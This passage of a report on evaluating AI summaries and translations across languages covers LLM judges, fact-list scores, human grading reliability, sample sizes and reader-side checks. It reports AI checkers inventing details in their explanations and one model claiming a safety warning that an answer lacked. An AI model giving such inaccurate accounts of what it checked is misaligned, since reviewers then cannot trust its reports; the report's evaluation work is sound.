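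The instructions may have contributed to the confusion, because they defined a perfectly faithful summary as one with no distortions "or omissions" while also requiring a separate hallucination score. A prompt for checking briefs should cover invented content and omissions in separate steps.

The drop may not have been entirely the judge's mistake. A check of individual facts found that Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini each represented at least 96% of them accurately in these short summaries, compared with 81% and 73% for two of ServiceNow's own models. The judge nevertheless gave its best hallucination scores, about 7, to the model with 73%, so choosing a model by those scores would have meant choosing the least accurate one. That model often exceeded the 100-word limit and may have scored well simply because it left out less.

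Fahimi and colleagues tested four combinations of dataset and task, and in each one the model with the highest ROUGE score was different from the model the judge rated best.

### Scores based on lists of facts

A fact list breaks the evaluation into smaller questions. Min and colleagues used key facts, which are short statements that each mention at most two or three names or things. A summary's completeness is the share of key facts it contains, and its conciseness is the share of its sentences that convey at least one key fact. Comparing two short statements is easier than searching a long document, which may be why human graders agreed more closely on key facts than on faithfulness (0.79 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

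The list determines what the score can detect. Min and colleagues chose categories to suit each field, such as official statements and counterarguments for news. Two experts preferred the resulting lists to general-purpose ones in 75% of comparisons. But none of the news categories covered conditions, so a clause about mine clearance would be counted only if it fit another category.

Fahimi and colleagues went further by labeling each fact as a main point or a supporting detail. Their Fact Preservation Score (FPS) rewards a summary for keeping main facts and penalizes it for keeping supporting ones:

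FPS = (main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

If a summary keeps 8 of 10 main facts and 5 of 20 supporting facts, the first part is 0.8 and the second is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Dropping only the five supporting facts would raise the score to 0.8.

This makes the score dangerous for briefs, because caveats are easily labeled as supporting detail. The prompt that creates the list defines a main point as a "central claim, finding, or action" and a supporting detail as "context, evidence, elaboration". Suppose the main points of the Tarsel statement are that the news comes from the ministry, that the crossing could reopen, and that the date is 14 March, while the mine clearance, the limit of 40 trucks and the prefect's objection are supporting details. A brief that includes all six facts scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, while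 one that includes only the three main points gets the top score of 1.

One of the study's own examples, a Windows page about camera settings, has a similar problem. The page warns that blocking access doesn't stop the Windows Hello sign-in feature, and that some desktop programs may still be able to use the camera. The list labels both exceptions as supporting details. GPT-4o's summary included both exceptions and three of the four main facts, and scored 0.25. A smaller model's summary included only one exception and two main facts, but scored 0.33. The lower-scoring summary would be more useful to someone worried about privacy.

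Fahimi and colleagues say that FPS is a poor measure on its own where readers need the details, as in audits and clinical trials, and that the two kinds of coverage can be reported separately. Separate figures are better for a brief. The person who knows the decision should also label any condition, limit or objection that affects it as a main fact, because restoring lost context reversed more than a third of the flipped decisions in Lee and colleagues' experiment on company filings.

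The study also scores summaries without the penalty, by the share of listed attributes they preserve for each person, organization or thing. On this measure, GPT-4o's camera summary scored highest of the four compared. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the lists and judged the summaries against them, and no one tested whether people prefer higher-scoring summaries. No one has tested the fact lists across languages either.

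### The Mozilla.ai test of checkers

Automated checkers can treat two languages differently even when the rules are identical. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a comparison of such checkers in English and Farsi by Roya Pakzad, working with Daniel Nissani. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered all of them. Three checkers then scored each answer against a policy on accuracy, safety and fairness, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. One of the two researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, also graded the answers by hand.

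With the policy in English, a checker called FlowJudge gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 4.65 out of 5 and its English answers 4.20. The human grader scored the Farsi answers lower, at 3.55 compared with 4.10 for English. Another checker, Glider, erred in the opposite direction, giving GPT-4o's English answers 2.2 out of 4 and its Farsi answers 1.3, although the human grader rated them almost equal.

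When only the language of the policy changed, Glider's score for the same answer moved by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's score rarely moved that far, but Pakzad and Nissani warn that it may look consistent only because it is lenient with nearly every answer.

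The checkers' explanations were also unreliable. Glider's included a criticism of an answer for misusing names that weren't in it, and an assumption that one user was Syrian, though the question didn't mention nationality. Invented details like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. A reviewer who can't read Farsi might find the explanations convincing, so each one should come with the passage it refers to.

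The test measured whether answers followed a policy, not whether summaries matched a source. It relied on one human grader, and Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of the changes may be random.

### Which measure suits which distortion

| Distortion | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Entailment or an LLM judge, applied to one claim at a time with the original source | May miss small changes, such as "could" becoming "will" |
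| Omission | Coverage of a fact list that someone wrote with the decision in mind | Can't find a point that is missing from the list |
| Misattribution | Entailment on claims that include the speaker's name, or speaker-by-speaker reconstruction for debates | Depends on the program identifying the right speaker in the source |
| Framing shift | An LLM judge that answers a narrow question, such as whether the brief is more certain than the source | Little evidence of agreement with people across languages |

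Word overlap isn't the best choice for any of these. But a team can still use it to check whether an update has changed a system's output, by running the same documents through both versions and reading the briefs that differ most.

No measure in the table assesses whether an error would change a decision or whether the source itself is true. A measure that uses a model as a judge may also have the same weaknesses as the summarizer. If both models misinterpret a Khmer legal term in the same way, the judge will rate the incorrect summary as faithful.

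## Testing a system on one's own languages and documents

Published error rates are a poor guide to how a system will handle a particular office's documents. Some come from texts on which a model had already made errors, and many others come from English documents summarized into other languages. An office can get a better estimate by testing the system on its own documents before relying on it.

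### Choosing the documents

The tester first lists the languages and genres the system will have to read (decrees, press releases, local news, social media posts) and whatever makes some documents hard, such as poor scans, dialect or a large number of speakers. The tester then draws documents at random from each combination that matters, because staff who pick documents by hand tend to choose the clean ones or the ones they remember.

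A sample that matches the workload can include too few documents in the rarer languages. If 5% of an aid agency's documents are in Khmer, a proportional sample of 100 contains only five of them, so it is better to take the same number from each language.

Recent documents are safest for testing, because a model may have seen older ones in training, along with published translations or summaries of them. Anyone who adjusts the prompt during the test should use a separate set of documents for that, because otherwise the prompt may suit only the test documents.

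### Grading without knowing who wrote the brief

Before the system writes anything, someone who understands the decision lists the points the summary must include. *Preserving What Matters* also sets its fact lists in advance, so that graders can't change their criteria after seeing a summary.

Graders who read both languages then compare each brief with the original. If the test covers several systems, their briefs should appear unlabeled and in random order, mixed with some human-written ones. The human briefs give the agency a realistic standard, since people make mistakes too.

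*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a form for grading translations that would need little change to work for briefs. The grader first says whether the text is free of errors, with "unsure" as an option. For each error, the grader highlights the wrong words and, where possible, the matching words in the source, then records the error's type and severity. Finally, the grader says whether they have captured all the important errors. For a brief, the error types would be hallucination, omission, misattribution and framing shift. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the brief, so the grader would mark the missing passage in the source.

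### How reliable human graders are

Graders can miss a large share of the errors in a translated summary if they don't compare it with the full source document. *Revisiting Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 Chinese summaries of English documents from three research collections. The makers of these collections had translated the summaries from English and reported high quality. When two expert translators compared the Chinese summaries with the full English documents, they found factual errors in 20% to 67% of the summaries, depending on the collection.

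One English summary called a former Minnesota Vikings football player an "Ex-Viking", and the Chinese version called him a former pirate. A checker who saw only the English summary could accept that translation, but the original conversation made the meaning clear. More than half of the translation errors in each collection were of this kind, where the original document would have resolved the ambiguity.

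Graders miss errors in a single pass even when they have the right source. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in news translations and then review a set of markings. Translators who reviewed their own work added 30% to 41% more errors, and those who reviewed a colleague's added 55% to 59%. They also deleted some markings, including about a fifth to a quarter of their colleagues'. The study covered only translation, but a brief that omits a condition is probably no easier to grade.

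Reviewers can also trust earlier error markings too much. Riley and colleagues added false markings to some of the earlier sets, and reviewers left 13% of the false markings unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. One reviewer kept 79%. An agency can add a few false markings of its own to see which reviewers are checking them.

Graders also disagree. Chen and colleagues' translators had a kappa of 0.67 on whether a summary contained an error. Mondshine and colleagues had people rate the completeness of summaries in eight languages, and agreement ranged from 0.35 in Chinese and Arabic to 0.65 in Hebrew. In *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), annotators marked differences in meaning between related documents in two languages, and the correlation between annotators was 0.44 for English and French and 0.65 for English and Italian. The studies use different statistics, so the figures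 aren't strictly comparable, but none is high enough to justify relying on one grader.

In Min and colleagues' test, agreement on faithfulness was 0.67 for news but 0.46 for medical literature. An agency that tests briefs of technical documents may need graders who know the field as well as the language.

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake or copy the same AI suggestion. Discarding difficult cases can also raise agreement. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, reports agreement only after removing the samples on which annotators disagreed most. Those samples may be the ambiguous texts that an office most needs to know about.

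Hiring graders online is cheap but risky. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of 124 crowd workers noticed a very obvious hallucination that the researchers had included as an attention check. Experts then checked a sample of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in a long source. Requiring graders to copy out the source passage behind each verdict would discourage this.

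For a small test, it makes sense to have one bilingual grader mark each brief and a second review the markings. If they still disagree about a possible consequential error, they can take the passage to the person who knows the decision.

### Separating translation errors from compression errors

If the test shows that briefs of Khmer documents often lose important conditions, the system may be misreading Khmer or cutting too much in every language. A human translator would help in the first case but not in the second.

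Researchers have used partial versions of a test that separates the two causes. *WikiLingua* (2020) compared summaries made from trusted translations with those made from machine translations, and attributed the difference to translation errors. Min and colleagues gave models the same documents in English and in Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's faithfulness score fell from 89% in English to 83% in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 70B's completeness score fell from 39% to 25%. The summaries of the Chinese documents were also in Chinese, so the drops could come from reading Chinese, writing it, or both.

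An office that wants briefs in English can keep the output language fixed. It needs a trusted human translation of each test document, and it grades four English texts against the same list of points:

- the full human translation
- the system's own full translation
- a brief that the system makes from the human translation
- a brief that the system makes from the original

Both briefs must have the same prompt and length limit. Here are invented results for 60 documents in each of three languages. Each figure is the number of documents for which the text had at least one consequential error.

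| Language | Human translation | System's full translation | Brief from human translation | Brief from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Khmer | 0 | 12 | 6 | 19 |
| Arabic | 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

In French, the brief fails about as often whether the system starts from the original or the human translation, so compression is the problem. A longer brief or a prompt that describes the decision might help. In Khmer, the brief from the original fails on 13 more documents than the brief from the human translation, and the system's full translation fails on 12 documents, so most of the Khmer failures come from translation.

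In Arabic, the system translates most documents well and condenses English about as well as it does in the other rows, but its briefs written directly from the original fail on 15 documents. The failures seem to occur when it has to translate and condense at the same time. The agency could have the system translate each document in full before summarizing it, then repeat the test.

Using the same documents for both briefs also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose five of the Arabic documents cause errors in both briefs, ten only in the brief from the original, and one only in the brief from the human translation. The five shared failures give no information about the effect of the source language, so the comparison depends on the split of ten to one. If the source language made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about 1% of tests. The French difference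 of seven to six could easily be due to chance.

This test depends on a good human translation. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that even the European Parliament's official translations had lost information. The first column helps check for this. If the human translation often fails items on the list, it needs correcting before anyone attributes errors to the system.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler method that works for systems that summarize first and translate second. They attributed an error to summarizing if it was already in the source-language summary, and to translating if it appeared only in the translated summary. Their two translators agreed well on these attributions (a kappa of 0.80).

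### What repeated runs add

The same system can write a good brief of a document on one run and a bad one on the next. Generating every brief five times shows how much the results vary by chance. If the number of French failures ranges from four to nine over the five runs, a difference of one failure between two columns is too small to distinguish from chance.

Repeats also help explain a failure. If all five briefs of a decree omit the same condition, the system probably can't handle that kind of text. If only one does, the system can handle it but sometimes doesn't, and an official who receives a single brief can't tell whether a condition is missing.

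### How many briefs a test needs

A test with no consequential errors doesn't show that the system never makes any. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent briefs contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Briefs tested | Upper limit if no errors found | Upper limit if one found |
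|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If a test of 300 briefs finds no misleading ones, the true rate of misleading briefs could still be as high as about 1%. With only 30 briefs, it could be as high as about 10%. At a rate of 1%, an office that produces 200 briefs a week would send out about two misleading ones in that time.

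Small tests are still useful for rejecting bad systems. If 10% of a system's briefs are misleading, a test of 30 briefs has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 2%, the chance is only 45%.

The limits assume that the briefs are independent, but repeated briefs of the same document are not. If the agency produces five briefs of each of 60 documents, and the five always succeed or fail together, the 300 briefs provide only as much evidence as 60, and the limit is about 5%. Ten near-identical press releases from one ministry cause the same problem.

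The limits also hold only if graders catch every error. If they catch only 70% of consequential errors, the upper limit on the true rate after finding none in 300 briefs rises from 1.0% to about 1.4% (1.0% ÷ 0.7).

Mondshine and colleagues estimate that a study needs around 400 summaries per language to find out whether an automatic score is related to human ratings. Two earlier studies used 150 and 90. An agency with 30 graded briefs in a language has too few to tell whether a vendor's score works in that language.

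### How an average hides a failing language

Suppose a vendor tests 300 briefs and reports that 2.7% of them contain a consequential error. These invented figures could lie behind that average:

| Language | Briefs | With a consequential error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Russian | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Khmer | 20 | 5 | 25.0% |
| All | 300 | 8 | 2.7% |

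A quarter of the Khmer briefs are misleading, but Khmer makes up so little of the sample that this barely affects the average. With only 20 Khmer briefs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%, and even 9% is more than three times the average.

Giving each language equal weight raises the average to 7.2%, but that figure is wrong for all four languages. The agency should report each language separately, with the number of briefs and the upper limit, because "no errors in Khmer" could mean no errors in six briefs. An average can also hide poor results on a difficult genre, such as scanned decrees.

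Graders may be harder to find for the languages where they are most needed. Mondshine and colleagues couldn't recruit native speakers of Yoruba or Japanese in their home countries, so they hired speakers living elsewhere. If an agency can't find anyone to grade Khmer briefs for the test, it will also have nobody to check them afterwards.

### Evidence that summarization remains unsolved

Some researchers argued in 2023 that language models had more or less solved summarization, because people often preferred the models' summaries to human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* disputes this with a large test of five models available in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models summarized Chinese novels, science papers, sets of English news articles, recorded talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

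Graders saw the source and six summaries in random order, one by a person and five by models, and didn't know that any of them was human. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the texts. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and for the information they contained. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude read more smoothly, which may explain why models did better in earlier studies that asked only for an overall preference.

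The models might have had an unfair advantage, since the human summaries were public and may have been in their training data. To test this, the researchers paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI. With these, the human lead in faithfulness and information grew for every type of text. Asking models to find and correct mistakes in their own drafts narrowed the gap only slightly.

The study screened its graders unusually strictly. Only 167 of 787 applicants qualified, by giving scores similar to an expert's on 20 examples. Agreement among the accepted graders was 0.70 or higher on every scale, but the study had excluded graders whose scores differed too much from the others', which raises agreement whether or not the majority is right. The experts were also allowed to use translation tools, and one expert in EU law covered the legal texts, so graders in some languages may have qualified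 by agreeing with someone who had read a translation.

The study is good evidence that models still trail careful human summarizers, but it doesn't show that the models' briefs are unsafe, because it compared ratings and didn't count consequential errors. A separate part checked claims against outside sources, which measures factuality instead of faithfulness. The legal texts were summarized in their own language, so they didn't test summarization across languages. Graders saw only 30 documents in each of the 24 languages, so even if they had found no serious errors in a language, the true rate could still have been about 10%.

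### The linguists' evaluation in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

Few organizations have published tests by people who know both the languages and the work. One exception is a 2025 project by the nonprofit Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation. Eight of its twelve linguists made 655 evaluations in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. They graded how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered questions that refugees and asylum seekers might ask. Because the project tested answers rather than summaries, its results don't give an error rate for briefs.

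Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* dataset (2025) contains 120 expert-written prompts. Linguists compared English and non-English answers on six points: whether the user could act on the answer, factual accuracy, tone and empathy, discrimination, safety and privacy, and refusals. Every model's answers were worse in the other languages, with the widest accuracy gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. Some Kurdish answers were complete nonsense.

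Comparing answers across languages exposed failures that a grader reading only one language might have missed. One prompt came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies and advised medical care, while every answer in the other languages listed remedies. Another answer, in Farsi, told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. That advice is fluent and might be harmless for a tourist, so a grader has to know the reader's situation to see the danger.

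The project also had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers, which included its own. Gemini flagged differences in tone and empathy in 159 cases, and the linguists in 241. The linguists often chose "unsure" when judging fairness, but Gemini never did. In several cases, Gemini reported a safety warning that the answer didn't contain.

Respond Crisis Translation concludes that AI can't replace human graders. The group provides human translation and campaigns for it, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but that interest doesn't easily explain the missing warnings. The factual scores from both the linguists and the model are weaker evidence. Taraaz notes that the linguists didn't always finish checking names and laws, and that the model had no search engine to check them with. An agency planning a similar test should allow time for checking facts, or grade only agreement with the source.

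### The comparison for humanitarian monitoring

In the other large test in this field, Nemkova and colleagues compared how six models labeled texts for human rights violations. The texts were 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, and 1,000 English news reports. They changed only the language of the instructions and collected about 78,000 labels. The table shows each model's average F1 score and how much that score varied between instruction languages. A high F1 score means the model found most violations and raised few false alarms.

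| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash-2.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Stable results can still be inaccurate. The top three models missed roughly 28% to 35% of violations, and GPT-4.1-mini missed about 45%. On 29 of the English reports, all four of the more stable models gave the same wrong label in every instruction language.

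Nemkova and colleagues conclude that training to follow instructions matters more than model size, and they recommend commercial models for work in lower-resource languages. Their comparison can't really separate the effects of training and size, because both of the weakest models were small. The recommendation also goes further than the data support. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, Claude scored 0.83, above its average, while Llama and Mistral wrongly flagged more than 80% of harmless texts, but none of the texts was in either language. An agency that receives reports in Burmese would still have to test whether any of these models can read them.

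## Checks for readers who cannot read the source

Testing a system requires graders who know both languages. An aid agency can find them for a test but not for every brief, and the logistics chief who gets a brief of the Tarsel statement late in the evening may have nobody to ask. Several checks could help her judge the brief herself. Researchers have tested most of them on people who, unlike her, could read the original but not the translation, so the results need some adapting to her situation.

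### What readers notice without help

One study did test people who could read only the translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 museum visitors in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations. In each message, a fictional visitor described a place in the museum she had been to. Participants rated the translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Some translations pointed to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suited a picture of sticky notes on a wall.

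In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the 63 participants who knew no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was odd ("a bristle instrument" for a stringed one). Misleading errors led everyone except proficient Spanish speakers to make worse choices, but had no significant effect on confidence. The researchers conclude that people often rely on doubtful translations because they don't know how to check them, not because they are sure the translations are right. In Martindale's dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, readers judged whether to believe a translation mostly by its fluency.

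A small study suggests that professional translators may be able to detect many translation errors without the source text. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025), four translators marked errors in Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages, first without the English and then with it a week later. The researchers judged that about 98% of the 333 reported errors were detectable from the Portuguese alone.

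The other eight errors, six of them major, are the kind a decision maker should worry about. In one, a steep mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In another, the translation left out a sentence telling buyers that they need an account to bid in an auction. The translators also knew English, so they could often guess the original wording from an awkward phrase, as when a "guest" on a website became a hotel guest, but the logistics chief can't do that with French. The systems dated from February 2024, and as translations become more fluent, fewer errors will be noticeable without the source.

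### How the six checks work

- Back-translation: a system translates the translation back into the original language, and the user compares the result with the original.
- Question-answer table: a model writes questions about the original and answers them twice, once from each text. The user looks for answers that differ.
- Error highlights: a program marks the words in the translation that it considers wrong, often with a color for severity.
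- Written explanation: a model reads both texts and describes the translation's faults in a few sentences.
- Second translation: another system translates the same original, and the user compares the two translations.
- Quoted passages: each claim comes with the source words behind it and a literal translation of them. The user decides whether the passage supports the claim.

### A comparison of four aids

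*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared the first four of these. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analyzed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual reviewer. They judged each translation first without help, then with one of the four aids, which the researchers assigned at random.

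Five bilingual annotators decided the correct answers by majority vote. Ten translations were safe, though five of these had small flaws, and the other ten were unsafe. The errors were artificial, such as a changed word or a missing phrase.

| Aid | Correct decisions without the aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Good translations recognized with the aid | Bad translations recognized with the aid |
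|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every aid except the highlights improved decisions significantly. The group with question-answer tables finished with the highest accuracy, but it had also started with the highest. Back-translation raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the tables by 10.6. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports tables over highlights and explanations, but not clearly over back-translation.

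Without help, participants correctly judged 73% of the good translations but only 51% of the bad ones, about the same as chance. Even with the tables, they approved 31% of the bad translations.

Explanations persuaded participants more than they should have. Participants found them as helpful as the tables (4.39 out of 5 for both), yet abandoned a correct decision after reading one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the tables and 7.2% for back-translation. An office choosing between these aids should therefore measure how each one affects decisions, as well as asking staff which one they like. The highlights were limited because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that they didn't show what the marked words meant.

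Each group had only 18 people, who judged single sentences that the annotators had mostly agreed on. Llama 3 70B, now an old model, wrote the explanations and the tables, so newer models might write better ones.

### The method behind the tables

The tables come from a method called AskQE, which Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, designed for people who can't read a translation they want to use. It has five steps:

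1. A model lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and an entailment model removes any that contradict it.
2. Another model writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts, about three per sentence.
3. That model answers the questions from the original.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from the result.
5. A program compares the two answers to each question.

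The user can look at the answers or at a score, which is the average similarity over the *N* questions:

score = (1/N) × Σ similarity(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

One of the similarity measures, F1, counts shared words, so like ROUGE, it can miss small but important changes. A reader who sees the two answers side by side is more likely to notice them.

In a test with artificial errors in five languages, F1 scores averaged 0.82 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.50 for those with a changed meaning. Scores differed much less for real errors. In medical texts that professional translators had marked, scores averaged 0.74 for translations with at most trivial errors and 0.69 for those with critical ones.

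Ki and colleagues then had a program accept or reject the medical translations by their scores. Its decisions agreed with the translators' markings in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for the best rival measure. This was a simulation without human users, and the figure doesn't show what share of critical errors the program caught. AskQE also had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". In a brief, such a change can make damage sound worse than it does in the source.

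### Why a back-translation can look right

Back-translation can expose serious errors. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They read 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. One group also saw back-translations, and the other saw a quality label from a program.

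In the back-translation group, 94% of physicians correctly withheld a dangerously wrong translation of an antibiotic prescription, compared with 53% in the group with labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. But most physicians in both groups approved a faulty warning about painkillers.

Overall, only the labels significantly improved the physicians' score, which gave more weight to decisions they were confident about. The labels worked better when the translation was good, while back-translation worked better when it was bad, perhaps because it made the physicians more suspicious of all the translations. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on multilingual machinery manuals, describes a study in which back-translation made 52 users more confident without improving their translations.

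A wrong translation can produce a perfect back-translation in several ways:

- The system goes word for word in both directions. According to *INVAR-Agri*, early research found that a bad translation of "tit for tat" could come back as "tit for tat". The foreign version may mean nothing to its readers.
- Two errors cancel out, a possibility that *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, could not rule out in its own results. Suppose a system translates "eventually" as *éventuellement*, which means "possibly". If it makes the same mistake on the way back, "eventually" returns.
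- The return step repairs the text. If a French translation speaks of "cleaning" mines, the system may still write "clearing" them, because that is the usual English phrase.
- English lacks the distinction that went wrong. A letter that addresses a minister with the familiar *tu* comes back with an ordinary "you".

Back-translation also sometimes garbles a good translation. A difference between the original and the back-translated text therefore shows that an error occurred, but not in which step.

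Newer models may hide fewer errors in round-trip translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate English texts through four languages in turn and back into English. They report that models told to translate faithfully tend to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of repairing it. The models also ranked in much the same order on other texts as on sentences designed to cause trouble, such as those with idioms or ambiguous phrases.

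That is good evidence for using round trips to compare systems, but they can rank systems correctly and still miss errors in individual sentences. *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. The language also matters. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, 97% of texts came back in acceptable condition from chains of widely used languages, but only 59% did from chains that included languages such as Hausa, Quechua and Guarani. With the next-best model, 32% did on those harder chains. Each chain had four languages, so a single round trip would be easier.

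### Which checks carry over to a brief

In both studies with English speakers, the one with physicians and the one with four aids, participants could read the source but not the output. The logistics chief can read the brief but not the French statement behind it. If she has a system translate the brief back into French, she gets a second text she can't read. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation is unsuitable for readers who know only the output language.

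| Check | Use for the reader of a brief |
|---|---|
| Back-translation | Not for checking the brief, but useful if she writes to the ministry in French |
| Question-answer table | Useful if one set of answers comes from the original |
| Error highlights | Possibly more useful than in the experiment, because she can read the marked words |
| Written explanation | Useful for finding doubtful points if it quotes both texts, but easy to trust too much |
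| Second translation | Useful, and tested on readers in her position |
| Quoted passages | Useful for checking single claims, but can't reveal what the brief omits |

Highlights and explanations need a program that can compare a brief with its foreign-language source. A program built to check translations might mark every brief as incomplete, because a brief leaves out most of the source on purpose.

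Quoted passages help even a reader who knows no French. She can recognize "40", "14 mars" and "Anna Velk", and look up a word such as *pourrait*. A text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the original, which catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the next sentence in the original changes their meaning. A different system from the one that wrote the brief should translate the passages, since the same system might repeat its mistake.

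### Second translations and shared errors

Martindale and Carpuat tested whether a second translation helped the intelligence analysts who read Persian comments only in English. Fourteen of the analysts saw the output of two neural systems side by side. The second translation multiplied their odds of correctly judging whether a comment was relevant by 2.26. With it, an analyst who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 87% of the time.

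The second translation did not significantly improve judgments of whether a comment was for or against its subject, which are closer to what a decision maker needs from a brief than judgments of relevance. The gain in relevance judgments may also be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers chose comments that the first system translated misleadingly and the second adequately. Most analysts liked having two translations, and their confidence rose, but it remained a good guide to their accuracy.

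The systems were deliberately different. One was trained on 200 languages, and the other was a commercial product trained on different data. Two of today's language models may be less independent. They learn from many of the same web pages, including the same bad translations, and they may fill a gap in an ambiguous sentence with the same likely wording. A scanning error in the source will affect the output of both.

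Studies of other tasks have found evidence of shared errors between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

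A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two systems each mistranslate 10% of sentences. If *p* is that rate and *r* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail on the same sentence is:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the two systems fail independently, *r* is 0 and the chance that both get a sentence wrong is 1%. If *r* were 0.77, as in the forecasting study, the chance would be 7.9%, and the second system would fail on about four out of five of the sentences that the first got wrong. Nobody knows whether translation errors are that closely related, and two wrong translations may still differ enough for the reader to notice a problem. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. A disagreement is more informative, although the reader can't tell which version is right. The reader should choose systems from different developers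 and take any disagreement that affects the decision to someone who knows the language.

### A question check for incoming documents

For readers of the output language, Ki and colleagues suggest translating the source into that language, writing questions from the translation, and comparing its answers with those from the output. This has a weakness if the same system produced both texts. A misreading of *pourrait* could appear in each, and the answers would match. The version below answers one set of questions directly from the original:

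1. The decision maker writes questions from the note about the decision, before reading the brief. A model adds questions about every speaker, condition, limit and hedge in the original, which can reveal omissions the reader would not think to ask about.
2. After the brief is ready, a model adds a question about each of its claims, to catch inventions.
3. A model that did not write the brief answers all the questions using only the original. It copies the exact source words for each answer, translates its answer into English, and writes "not stated" if the original has no answer.
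4. In a separate session, a model answers the same questions using only the brief. It must not see the original or the earlier answers, or it might fill gaps in the brief with what it has read there.
5. A program confirms that the copied words appear in the original.
6. The decision maker compares the answers.

As with automatic scoring, the questions must not give away the answer, so "Does the reopening depend on anything?" is better than "What must happen before the crossing can reopen?"

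Here is a faulty brief of the Tarsel statement:

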